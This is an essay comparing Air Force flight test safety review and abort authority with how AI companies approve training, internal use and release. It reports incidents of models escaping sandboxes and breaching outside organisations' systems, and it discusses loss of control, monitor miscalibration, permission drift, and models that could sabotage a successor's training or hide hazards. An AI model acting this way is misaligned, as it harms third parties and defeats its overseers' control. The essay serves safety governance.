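# Applying flight test safety review and abort authority to frontier AI development

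## How a flight test is approved, and what is being compared with it

Flight test safety review is how an organisation that tests aircraft decides whether a hazardous flight may go ahead. Before the flight, engineers write down what could go wrong, people outside the project check their work, and a named commander or manager accepts the remaining risk in writing. During the flight, the crew works within limits agreed beforehand and stops the test if it goes outside them. Frontier AI development is the training, testing and use of frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies doing this work also take steps whose results they cannot fully predict. What would such a company need in order to review those steps and stop them as a flight test organisation does?

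A flight test organisation has a rule about which activities need permission, a form for hazards, reviewers with no stake in the result, one person who signs the approval, and crews who know what will make them stop. These are matters of procedure and authority, with little that is specific to aircraft, so an AI company could copy them. It is harder to say whether they would work as well there, because flight testers can usually predict fairly well what the aircraft will do next, while AI developers often can't do the same for a model.

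### One test, from plan to closure

The US Air Force Test Center's *Test Safety Review Policy* (2022), numbered AFTCI 91-202, sets out the procedure for approving a flight test in 44 pages. The Center tests aircraft, weapons and engines through two test wings and the Arnold Engineering Development Complex. The November 2022 edition still seems to be in force. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) lists it as current for Edwards Air Force Base in California, and a supplement that the US Air Force (2026) issued in May for the Arnold complex still refers to it.

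Suppose a squadron at Edwards wants to fly a modified fighter faster than it has flown before. The work starts with the test team, which usually comes from a single unit and consists of a project pilot, one or more test engineers and a manager. They plan the flights, carry them out and report the results. One of them, the safety plan author, writes a safety plan containing the test hazard analyses and general rules on matters such as weather, chase aircraft and how the team will work up to the highest speed. There is normally one hazard analysis form for each hazard that the test itself creates, such as flutter, a vibration that can tear a wing off. The safety plan author must also state the residual risk, which is the risk left after all planned precautions, because somebody will have to accept it.

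In April 2026, Aerospace Testing International reported that the Center had built a generative AI tool that writes first drafts of test plans and hazard analyses in minutes. Engineers still have to review, edit and validate the drafts.

A test safety officer helps the team find hazards, advises on suitable reviewers, and signs to confirm that the documents meet the standard. The officer is trained in the process and comes from the wing's safety office or the test unit. The unit's commander also signs, which at this stage means only that the unit thinks its plan is ready for outsiders to examine.

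Those outsiders form the safety review board. Its members are a chair, technical reviewers who know the relevant engineering, and operations reviewers who have experience of similar tests. None of them may have a vested interest in the test's success. They look for weak precautions and hazards the team missed, and settle an overall risk level, which may be higher than the one the team proposed. They then recommend whether to proceed, but someone else makes the decision. If the members cannot agree and the chair has to settle the point, the chair records the disagreement in the summary that goes to the decision-maker.

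That person is the test execution authority, the named commander who permits the test by signing to accept its residual risk. Riskier tests require a more senior commander, from the head of a squadron up to the head of the Center. A commander's silence never counts as consent, however long the team has waited.

Even after the plan is signed, the team cannot improvise. It writes test cards, step-by-step checklists for each flight, which a senior member of the organisation must approve before use. The team may reorder the cards only if it keeps to the planned build-up, in which it approaches a hazardous or unknown condition in small steps and checks each result against prediction. Before take-off, the team reviews the hazards, the precautions and the criteria for deciding whether the planned step may begin (the go/no-go decision). If the test plan and the safety plan conflict, the team follows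 the safety plan. Demsher describes the whole package as a contract between the test team and the commander who signed it.

Suppose the fighter starts to shake at a speed where the simulation showed no shaking. This is an unexpected test event, something the team did not predict or plan for. The team puts the test on hold, and only the commander who signed, or someone higher, can let the suspended part resume. When the flying is over, the team closes the package, which takes the test off the commander's list of active risks. The team also files its lessons where later teams can search for them.

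In its policy on what it calls a safety mindset, the Air Force Test Center warns that nobody should assume a test is safe merely because a board has reviewed it and a commander has approved it. People are supposed to keep looking for hazards that everyone missed. NASA's Armstrong Flight Research Center, also at Edwards, has a similar arrangement, with an Airworthiness and Flight Safety Review Board and a review process that covers all flight activities and hazardous ground tests.

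### How a company builds and uses a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, gives a standard account of the stages of AI development. After collecting and cleaning data, developers pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. The model gradually learns patterns that let it interpret new material. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet adapted to any particular use.

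Developers shape the model's behaviour through further training. They fine-tune it on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters or, for mathematics and code, an automatic check that the answer is right. The developer picks the scoring rule, but the model learns whatever habits score well, and these are not always the ones the developer intended.

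AI developers also test their models. Capability tests measure what a model can do, for instance whether it can finish a long programming job or give useful help with dangerous biology. Safety tests measure how it behaves, for instance whether it refuses harmful requests or stays within its permissions. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification, and the stages generally overlap, so the tests are not a single gate between training and use. The flight test equivalent would be rebuilding the aircraft between flights. Systems also often do well under controlled conditions and worse in real use, a known weakness of the tests that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls an "evaluation gap".

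Internal deployment is the use of a model by its own developer, often before or without public release. It has become the normal way of working at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to company figures that Quartz (2026) reported in June, Claude accounted for more than 80% of code contributions to Anthropic's codebase, and engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as two years earlier. Outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally or what safeguards they apply. This stage is probably the most awkward for the comparison with flight test, because a prototype fighter sits in a hangar between test flights, while a model in internal use may work on the developer's software all day, perhaps including the software that will train or monitor the next model.

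Release makes the model available to customers or to the public. Companies usually release a model as part of a larger system. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. The company can keep changing the system after release, often by further fine-tuning, and it can withdraw access. Some developers instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download, and nobody can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

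Leading developers' closest equivalent to AFTCI 91-202 is a safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities or risks require which safeguards. Under such a policy, a model that could give real help to someone making a biological weapon might need stricter security and better filters before customers could use it. Developers usually layer these safeguards. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* describes them combining measures in training, deployment and later monitoring to limit the damage when any one measure fails.

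A safety framework therefore covers some of the same ground as a safety plan, since both tie dangers to precautions, but it applies to models in general rather than to one test. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) asks what the engineering of critical systems such as aircraft flight control could offer to the people who write and apply these frameworks. It begins with the question "What is the system?", which is a practical one for a review board because approval of one system does not extend to another. The board at Edwards examines a particular aircraft with particular modifications. At an AI company, the system under review might be the base model, the same model after another month of reinforcement learning, or that model together with the tools and permissions that turn it into an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision.

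At the Center, the test execution authority must be a government official, while the manufacturer, which wants its aircraft to pass, is normally a separate firm. An AI company, by contrast, designs the model, tests it, decides how much risk is acceptable and sells the result. Even if it set up a board and appointed a signatory, both would still work for the firm that needs the model to be approved.

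### O'Connor's lessons from flight test

Michael O'Connor made this comparison in December 2023 in *The Right Stuff for AI*, which drew three lessons for AI from the history of flight testing. O'Connor, a major in the US Space Force, had been a flight test engineer at the Air Force Test Center, working on remotely piloted aircraft, before he took up a fellowship at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

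O'Connor wanted design standards that take the human operator into account. The US military standard on flying qualities gives numbers for how an aircraft should respond, both on its own and with a pilot at the controls. O'Connor thought that if developers shared what they learned about AI failures, the lessons might in time lead to comparable numbers, stricter for a medical or military system than for one that picks a recipe. He left open who should maintain such a standard, but suggested that a consortium of public and private bodies could.

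He advised testing systems on realistic tasks rather than under ideal conditions, and examining how AI systems interact with one another and with the world, from the training data to later modifications. He granted that nobody can test every use and every abuse. The evaluation gap, in which a model's score under ideal conditions is a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere, has since supported his main point.

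The remaining lesson, envelope expansion, draws most on aviation. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and other conditions for which its designers built it. Testers start in the middle, where they trust the design and the modelling most. They taxi slowly, then fast, and the first flight may be only a take-off, a circuit of the airfield and a landing. They then move outwards in steps until they have shown safe performance at the limits of the design, and their results determine what ordinary pilots may do. O'Connor proposed that AI developers also define an envelope, covering where people should use a system and how it should behave. Software limiters could enforce it, or at least warn the operators when the system crosses a boundary. Testers would have to keep checking the limits, since the system and its surroundings can change.

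O'Connor conceded that modern AI is less predictable than a flight control system, and that the same input can produce different outputs for reasons nobody can see. Its envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and may keep moving if the system goes on learning. He did not know whether these problems came from the nature of AI, a lack of instruments for measuring it, or a lack of the decades of experience that aviation has. He took some comfort from medicine, where long effort has produced real insight into a system as complicated as the human body. Technology firms also had a different culture and accepted risks that flight testers would not, because developers can repair software much faster than a flawed prototype aircraft and AI failures had so far rarely killed anyone.

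These concessions weaken the case for envelope expansion more than the rest of his argument. Airspeed is measured on a single scale, and a pilot who has flown at 400 and then 450 knots has some idea of what 460 will be like. Developers have no agreed scale for measuring how far a newly trained model is from the previous one in the respects that matter for safety. When predictions are doubtful, the Air Force Test Center's remedy is to take smaller steps, which is a good remedy but requires someone to be able to judge the size of a step.

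O'Connor wrote about testing and envelopes but said little about who has the power to stop a programme. The editor's introduction to his article mentions that OpenAI's board tried to fire the company's chief executive in November 2023, reportedly over how fast to push development. That was a dispute about this power, and the article never returns to it. In O'Connor's scheme, the operators may get a warning when an AI leaves its envelope, but he names nobody who must then halt the work or who could refuse to let it restart.

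AI companies do sometimes stop training, as *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 2 September 2026. Three months earlier, according to Quartz, Anthropic had declined to call for an immediate pause by a single company, arguing that it would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation the moment required. The company argued that a credible slowdown would need several leading developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others had stopped. The two positions are compatible, since suspending some training is a much smaller step than ceasing to compete. Still, a manager deciding whether to stop a training run will have that argument in mind, while a test team at Edwards has no competitor to worry about when its aircraft starts to shake. The Air Force Test Center procedure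 requires the team to stop on suspicion alone and discuss afterwards whether to continue.

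## Choosing which steps of AI development need approval

A flight test is divided into test points, each a particular speed, height and manoeuvre at which the team wants data, and the commander's signature covers the points in the plan. Training a frontier model has few natural breaks. The model changes a little with every batch of data, and the company's staff may be using one version while the next is being trained. Before a company can require permission for the risky steps, somebody has to decide where one step ends and the next begins.

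An approval point is a step in developing or using a model that may not begin without a recorded decision. The Air Force Test Center requires approval for every ground or flight test that uses its people, aircraft or ranges, but the amount of review varies. When a test amounts to routine flying, a test safety officer and at least one other independent reviewer can send it through a short review if they all agree that the risk is negligible. An AI company would struggle to use this shortcut, because nobody has yet established what normal operation looks like for a new frontier model. The Center treats the hazards of a new system's first tests as test hazards for the same reason.

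It makes more sense for a company to require approval for steps that make some new harm possible and that a manager can still hold back than to send every experiment to a board, which would soon stop reading anything carefully. Seven steps seem to meet both conditions, listed roughly in the order companies reach them.

### Where new harms become possible

The earliest step that could require approval is the start of a large training run. During pretraining the model only predicts text and cannot act on anything, so the run itself is close to harmless. But it produces weights that somebody could steal, and Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), includes weight theft among the routes to catastrophic harm. At this point reviewers have only forecasts based on earlier models and smaller runs, and these may fail. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among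 its limitations that a model's capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The argument for requiring approval here is mostly practical, since managers will find it harder to shelve a model after paying for months of training.

During training, developers save copies of the model called checkpoints. Continuing past a checkpoint adds little new danger, although a thief would want a late checkpoint nearly as much as the finished model. Reviewers have much better evidence at this stage because they can test the model itself and compare the results with the forecast. The tests may still underestimate the model's abilities, because a base model that has not learned to follow instructions can fail at a task it could do after a little fine-tuning.

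Reinforcement learning with tools is the first step at which training can hurt outsiders. Tools let a model do more than produce text, such as run code or open a web page. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). Axios also described a run of incidents at frontier companies in which models being tested escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them. The approval point should therefore cover both this training and any test in which the model has tools.

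OpenAI reached a similar view in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the Hugging Face breach, it paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, one of its earlier models. It had previously focused monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, which left some runs with tools unmonitored. By this stage, reviewers can have results from checkpoints, smaller runs and sandbox tests. The sandbox tests may be the most useful, because an engineer can check whether a network connection is closed without understanding the model.

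At first internal use, the model starts working on real code and staff rely on the results. The danger peculiar to this step is loss of control. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines this as the point at which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure or tests in time to prevent serious harm. Reviewers now have safety tests of a nearly finished model but little experience of how it behaves over weeks of ordinary work, which can bring surprises. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on outside organisations' websites, with minimal effect in the cases found so far.

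A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. It may write training code, filter data or run safety tests for the next model, and Anthropic warns that a misaligned system in that position could manipulate both the successor's training and the evidence about its safety. The best evidence for approving this step is a record of the model's internal use, if the company has waited long enough to collect one. But the model may start this work on the day staff first use it. Claude already contributes most of the code at Anthropic, so a manager who lets staff program with a new model has probably also let it work on the next one, unless the approval excludes that work.

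An AI agent's permissions widen through many small decisions. A team may ask for access to another part of the codebase, for the agent to run certain commands without human approval, or for longer unsupervised sessions. The possible harm depends on the permission. Reviewers have unusually good evidence for judging these requests, because they can read logs of the same model doing similar work with less access. But this approval point is also the easiest to skip, because no single request seems important enough for a meeting.

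Public release adds many users, some of whom will try to misuse the model. Reviewers have the most evidence at this step, including the record of internal use and any tests by outsiders. But if a company required approval only at release, the Hugging Face breach would have happened before the reviewers first met.

### Build-up and the size of a step

Under the Air Force Test Center policy, the test team must define its build-up clearly in advance, and may need finer steps where predictive analysis is missing or doubtful. The team should also write down its criteria for continuing and, "more importantly", for stopping. For example, engineers might plan to raise a fighter's speed by 50 knots at a time if their flutter model has matched its behaviour on every flight so far, but by only 10 knots if the model has been wrong once.

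The Center also lets a team split a large project into smaller safety plans, one for each phase, so that approving an early phase does not commit anyone to the later ones. Risk levels can also differ within one plan, as in the policy's example of a project that is high risk above 800 knots and medium risk below. An AI company could similarly approve a training run up to a given checkpoint, without tools, and require another decision for anything beyond that.

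OpenAI did something close to a build-up in August 2026. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it strengthened and attacked its own research environments. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold so it could first do smaller runs, check the model's behaviour and test the safeguards. This order follows the Center's standards. But OpenAI did not say which results would allow the large run to start or which would cancel it, and a test team would have had to write those criteria down.

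Developers lack a scale for judging the size of a step, though Anthropic once had a rough one. From October 2024, its policy called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or after six months of accumulated improvements from later training. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so doubling both would trigger an assessment. The time limit had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this pushed teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over thorough ones.

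This scale measures what goes into a model and is a poor guide to what the model will do. A model could acquire a dangerous skill well before the fourfold mark, or gain internet access without any increase in compute. The scale did let staff work out in advance when they would reach the mark. In the version of the policy in force since July 2026, the test is instead whether a model is "significantly more capable" than those whose risks the company has already analysed, which someone has to judge after the model exists. A sensible build-up would probably use both, with a fixed limit on compute for the next step and a new assessment of capabilities before the step after that.

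### What counts as a major change

The Center separates major changes from minor ones so that a team can't get a plan approved and then substantially alter it without further review. Major changes include test conditions beyond those already approved, newly identified hazards, alterations to the agreed precautions and anything that could change the risk level. For a major change, the team has to plan for it, submit it to independent reviewers, preferably those who saw the original plan, and get a new signature before continuing.

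The rules favour caution in two ways. If a test's risk level changes, the commander responsible for the higher of the old and new levels has to sign, so a team cannot avoid a senior commander by declaring its own test safer. A squadron commander can approve adding an intermediate point to the build-up as a minor change, but a team may not treat removing a point that belongs to the safety build-up as minor.

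An AI company could adopt most of this as it stands. Giving the model a new tool, opening it to a new group of users or weakening the monitoring would be major changes, and so would a test result that revealed an unexpected skill. Adding another filter or an extra evaluation would usually be minor. Another month of reinforcement learning on the same model is harder to classify. The Center's test is whether the change stays within what the reviewers approved, which can be judged only if the approval specified how much further training it covered, on which kinds of task and with which tools.

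Replacing one model with another should count as a major change even if the staff, tools and permissions all stay the same. Carlucci and colleagues found this problem by modelling a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. They used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a way to identify how ordinary variation in work can add up to an accident without any part failing. When the company upgrades its agent, the agent's behaviour changes immediately, but the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. This mismatch is most likely when staff get the new model before full testing or before anyone has updated the monitors.

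Their remedy requires the company to detect the mismatch and then either strengthen the safeguards or confine the model to what the existing safeguards can handle. Under a change rule based on this remedy, a new model would start with fewer permissions than its predecessor and get the rest back as the company recalibrated its monitoring, much as a test pilot who has flown the old version of the fighter still begins testing the modified one in the middle of its envelope.

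Permissions can also drift while the model stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe exceptions piling up over weeks and months, staff deleting monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, and review requirements staying fixed while the amount of AI-written code grows. Each adjustment is reasonable, but they all loosen control because they come from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and the tedium of false alarms. As a result, protections meant to back each other up let the same problems through.

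If approval depends only on the size of each change, this will go unnoticed, because no single exception is a major change. The Center also requires teams to review their safety plans at least every three years, even when nobody has proposed a change, which would in principle catch the problem. A company that replaces its models several times a year would need a review every few months. Carlucci and colleagues suggest what the review could examine, including the number and age of permission exceptions and the amount of AI-written code per available reviewer.

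Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, which describe how companies intend to operate, and did not observe either problem inside a company. The replacement problem follows almost directly from how monitoring works, so it probably occurs to some degree wherever a company upgrades its agents without retuning the monitors. Only the companies' own records can show how far permissions have drifted. Carlucci and colleagues also noticed that published frameworks name somebody who may expand a deployment but nobody who may shrink it, so a review that found too many permissions would have no obvious recipient.

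### The wait before a model helps build the next

One approval point is the use of a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), proposed a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. If a frontier model had significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it for this purpose until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

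Anthropic is trying a shorter version on its own. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei said that the company may extend the period and that even a limited delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The same announcement included a delay to pretraining the company's next model. Anthropic had also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, which suggests that it can decide on internal use separately.

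The critics include Häggström (2026), who thinks Anthropic should stop outright. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude would take AI beyond human control. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that by 84 days, assuming nothing else advances in the meantime. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

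The arithmetic is hard to dispute as a measure of delay, but the wait could still be useful for review if the company spent it recalibrating the monitors and watching the model do less sensitive work. Two weeks might be enough to retune some detectors, though it seems short for learning how a model behaves on projects that last a month. A longer wait would further delay the new model's help with AI development. The Straits Times cites a finding by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. But the company can keep using its older models during the wait, so it loses only the difference between the old model's help and the new one's.

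The larger weakness is that the trial sets a waiting period but no test for the model to pass, so the work may begin once the 14 days are over. Requiring a signature, as Edwards does, would turn the waiting period into an approval point, and the person signing would need to say what the company had learned during those days.

The wording also doesn't make clear which work has to wait. A new model that repairs a general programming tool is not doing research aimed at better models, but the researchers who build the next model may use that tool every day. It is also unclear when training ends, and therefore when the 14 days begin, if the company keeps fine-tuning the model after people start to use it. The rule needs to define both research aimed at better models and the end of training before anyone could audit it.

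### What the existing frameworks cover

Company frameworks cover some steps before release, but unevenly. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the more severe "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A commentary on the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, adds that High cyber capability probably also requires protection against misaligned behaviour during large-scale internal use. This uncertainty matters because staff need to know for certain whether a step requires approval.

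The Critical rule was first seriously tested in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of internal evaluations and advice from experts, OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools, and as of 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused until they met stricter security requirements. The rule restrained development, but it could do so only once there was a capable model to evaluate, which is an argument for adding earlier decisions at the start of the run and at its checkpoints. OpenAI is now rewriting the framework to unify its safeguards across training and deployment.

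OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is looser about timing. Risk assessment "may" take place at any stage, including development, so early review is allowed but not required. Carlucci and colleagues note that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI obliges developers to evaluate and mitigate systemic risks. But they found that neither the Code nor California's law on frontier AI defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. Two companies could therefore both comply and still disagree about whether a change to an internal agent's permissions raises the risk of losing control.

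Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The current policy relies more on risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months regardless of when it releases models. Each report covers the models Anthropic has released and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models covered in earlier reports. An internal model used for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies.

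Anthropic has a review process before internal deployment, and a designated officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The policy does not list which decisions are relevant, so outsiders cannot tell whether a new checkpoint or a wider set of permissions would need the officer's approval. If Anthropic starts using a riskier model internally between reports, it discusses the decision in its next report. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, so the model may have been used on Anthropic's code for a month or more before the public learns of the risks.

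## Writing the hazard analysis

Once a company decides that a step needs approval, somebody has to write down how it could go wrong, in enough detail for outsiders to check. Flight testers do this on a test hazard analysis, a form that covers one hazard and usually fits on one page. Its fields follow the course of an accident, from the cause to the hazard it produces to the mishap that follows unless somebody acts in time.

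### The fields of the form

The Air Force Test Center defines a hazard as any condition that could cause a mishap. *Simplifying the Test Hazard Analysis* gives an example from the Honda Research Institute's testing of an electric aircraft that takes off vertically. The hazard is that a rotor blade breaks and comes off. One cause is too much stress on the blade, perhaps from vibration or a manufacturing defect, and another is damage from a bird or debris. The effect field records what happens if nobody controls the hazard. Here the aircraft probably becomes uncontrollable, and fragments fly off at speed.

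Minimising procedures prevent the causes from leading to the hazard. Before the test, Honda's staff clear the area of debris and inspect the blades, and the ground crew watches for birds. Each procedure should address a particular cause or effect, so that a reviewer can quickly spot any cause that no procedure addresses.

Corrective actions keep a hazard from leading to a mishap. People take them after the blade has come off, and Honda's team writes them out as emergency procedures. To limit the harm, the team also keeps bystanders far away and puts the remote pilot behind a barrier. But it found nothing that would save the aircraft, which was too immature to keep flying after losing a blade, so it left the loss of the aircraft rated as catastrophic. An AI company will probably have to leave some fields empty too, which is more useful to a board than filling them with measures nobody believes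 in.

The form also includes ratings of the mishap's severity and likelihood, and a comments field for supporting information that does not itself help prevent an accident. Because one page leaves little room for reasoning, Honda's engineers first fill in a longer worksheet, with a paragraph justifying each rating. Oxford introduced the worksheet for colleagues without formal flight test training, which nearly everyone at an AI company also lacks.

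The Center is strict about wording. Procedures use "must", "will" or "shall", and should specify who acts, when and how often. "The team will monitor vibration" is too vague, while "the structures engineer will check the vibration display after every test point" specifies who checks and when. Authors generally leave out standard practice, because everyone has to follow it, and design features that nobody added for the test. For example, they would leave out a flight control system with triple redundancy but include an independent system for ending the flight.

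These exclusions would shorten many lists of AI safeguards. A developer trains its model to be honest, and its engineers review one another's code, whether or not anyone plans a risky trial. These practices may affect how likely an accident is, but a board can't learn from them what the team will do differently because this step is dangerous.

### The order of controls

The Air Force Test Center ranks hazard controls from best to worst. The best option is to remove the hazard by redesigning the test or the aircraft, or by not flying. If that isn't possible, the team changes its method to make the hazard rarer or less harmful, for instance through build-up. Safety devices come next, such as a parachute that pulls an aircraft out of a spin, followed by warning devices and instruments that somebody actively watches. Procedures and training come last, for cases where changing the design or the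 method is impractical.

Oxford illustrates the top of the list with an aircraft that might lose control near the ground because it descends into its own disturbed air. Computer modelling predicts the danger just beyond the planned test point. The team takes the pilot off the aircraft, which removes the worst effect however accurate the modelling is. The team then checks the modelling with a small-scale version of the aircraft and, in Oxford's account, finds it badly wrong.

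An AI company could use the same ranking. Denying a model access to the code that protects its weights removes a hazard, and having it work on copies first changes the method. A lock that rejects unapproved changes is a safety device, monitors are warning devices, and human code review is a procedure. The controls near the top of the ranking keep working when staff are tired or in a hurry, and they depend less on anyone understanding the model.

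Companies have relied heavily on the lower end. Carlucci and colleagues note that both Anthropic and OpenAI described monitoring internal agents after a session had ended. Such a monitor may report a bad change after a reviewer has accepted it. Running the monitor before that decision would make it more like a lock, but engineers would have to wait for it.

### Who should write it

In flight test, a trained member of the project team writes the hazard analysis and must refresh that training every year. The author searches an archive of earlier hazard analyses and lessons from similar tests. Oxford warns against starting with past work, even if the team flew a similar test a few weeks ago, because people then copy the old measures into a situation that has changed. His team first brainstorms with the people who designed the system, and only then reads accident investigations and its own earlier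 work. It also used to consult a NASA database, but no longer can.

AI companies have begun to accumulate material for such an archive. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to third parties' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it real access. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which was discovered only when staff were collecting transcripts for METR, a nonprofit evaluator.

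Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents, and a similar one at the UK AI Security Institute, to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The models reasoned their way to convenient conclusions, and they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in system cards, the documents it publishes about its models, so an author who searched the archive before those tests would have found them. Brainstorming with the engineers who built the test environment might have turned up the misconfigured connection.

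The training team is the closest match to a flight test team. It knows what has changed since the last model and will have to carry out the procedures. Oxford describes struggling to get details from engineers who knew their system so well that they found it hard to explain, and an outsider would have the same trouble with the people who design a model's training. But the training team wants its model approved. The Center accepts this conflict of interest because independent reviewers check the work, so the arrangement depends on how good those reviewers are.

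A company's safety researchers know more than its training team about how models fail. Anthropic's pilot risk report (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four staff members as authors and two others as internal reviewers, and METR reviewed it separately. Safety staff could write hazard analyses the same way, but under the Center's rules the writers would no longer count as independent reviewers. Few companies will have enough specialists to fill both roles at every approval point. The training team might also see the analysis as someone else's responsibility.

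An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access close to an employee's, has less to gain from approval. Such an evaluator could also ask engineers what a report left out. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. But an embedded evaluator is more useful on the board than as the writer of the analysis, because an outsider can't commit the company's staff to a procedure and would be a poor judge of an analysis they had written.

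AI models already draft hazard analyses at Edwards. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) argues for using language models to automate part of the work, with human oversight at critical steps, because hazard analysis is laborious and depends on scarce experts. Carlucci and colleagues had one model propose ways accidents could happen and a separate instance sort them into groups. They warn that this can skew which possibilities people consider. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment risk.

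A model that helps write the hazard analysis for its own release might omit the route it would use to cause harm, or share the blind spots of the model under test. The danger is smaller if people brainstorm first and the model can only add to their list. On balance, the training team should write the form with help from a safety specialist, much as the test safety officer helps at Edwards. The team should then use an older model to look for omissions.

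### A systematic search for hazards

Even a team that brainstorms well has no good way of knowing which hazards it missed. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius proposed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers already use in aviation, rail and the car industry. Analysts use it to work out how each command in a system could be missing, wrong, mistimed or of the wrong duration. STPA is also known in flight testing, where the Flight Test Safety Committee (2020) invited a speaker whose paper on it had won an award at the Society of Experimental Test Pilots.

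Google's reliability engineers illustrate the method in an article published by USENIX, a computing association. Their example is a program that reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than its quota.

The analysis has four stages:

1. Analysts decide where the system begins and ends, and list the losses that its stakeholders won't accept, such as an outage. They then list the hazards, meaning states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. A critical service with too few resources is one. Turning each hazard round gives a constraint: every service must have the resources it needs.
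2. They draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, what those commands act on and what information comes back. A controller can be a person, a team, a program or an AI agent. At Google, the program sends a command to cut a quota and receives figures on how much the service is using.
3. They take each command and ask when it would be unsafe. Somebody might fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keep it up for too long or too short a time. Cutting a quota below what the service needs is a command that does harm.
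4. They look for loss scenarios, which explain how the unsafe command could come about. The controller may reason badly or receive false information. A correct command may also fail to arrive, or the system may not respond as expected.

Google's engineers had put a lot of work into the calculation that adjusts quotas and less into the figures it used. If those figures were too low, the program would work as designed and still give the service too little quota. When this happened in 2021, the program delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could object, but nothing alerted anyone that the cut was pending, and it caused a significant outage.

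Google's first pilot of STPA took two engineers five months, working part-time. According to Mylius, who cites Google's account, finding the same defects earlier would probably have let the company prevent at least four major incidents. Google now estimates that each analysis takes a few engineer-weeks, and it has found hundreds of scenarios across its systems. This is good evidence that a software company has the staff time for STPA, but weaker evidence that the method would find the hazards of a frontier model. Outages are familiar events, and Google could compare its results with past incidents.

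Mylius answers some of the other objections. Someone who already works in system safety can learn STPA in a few weeks, and a company can start with the losses that worry it most. STPA is subjective, but so is any alternative when there is little data. The proposed trial would assign one or two people to a single threat, compare their list with the company's existing one, and track the cost. If the new list added nothing serious, the company would have lost a few months of those people's time.

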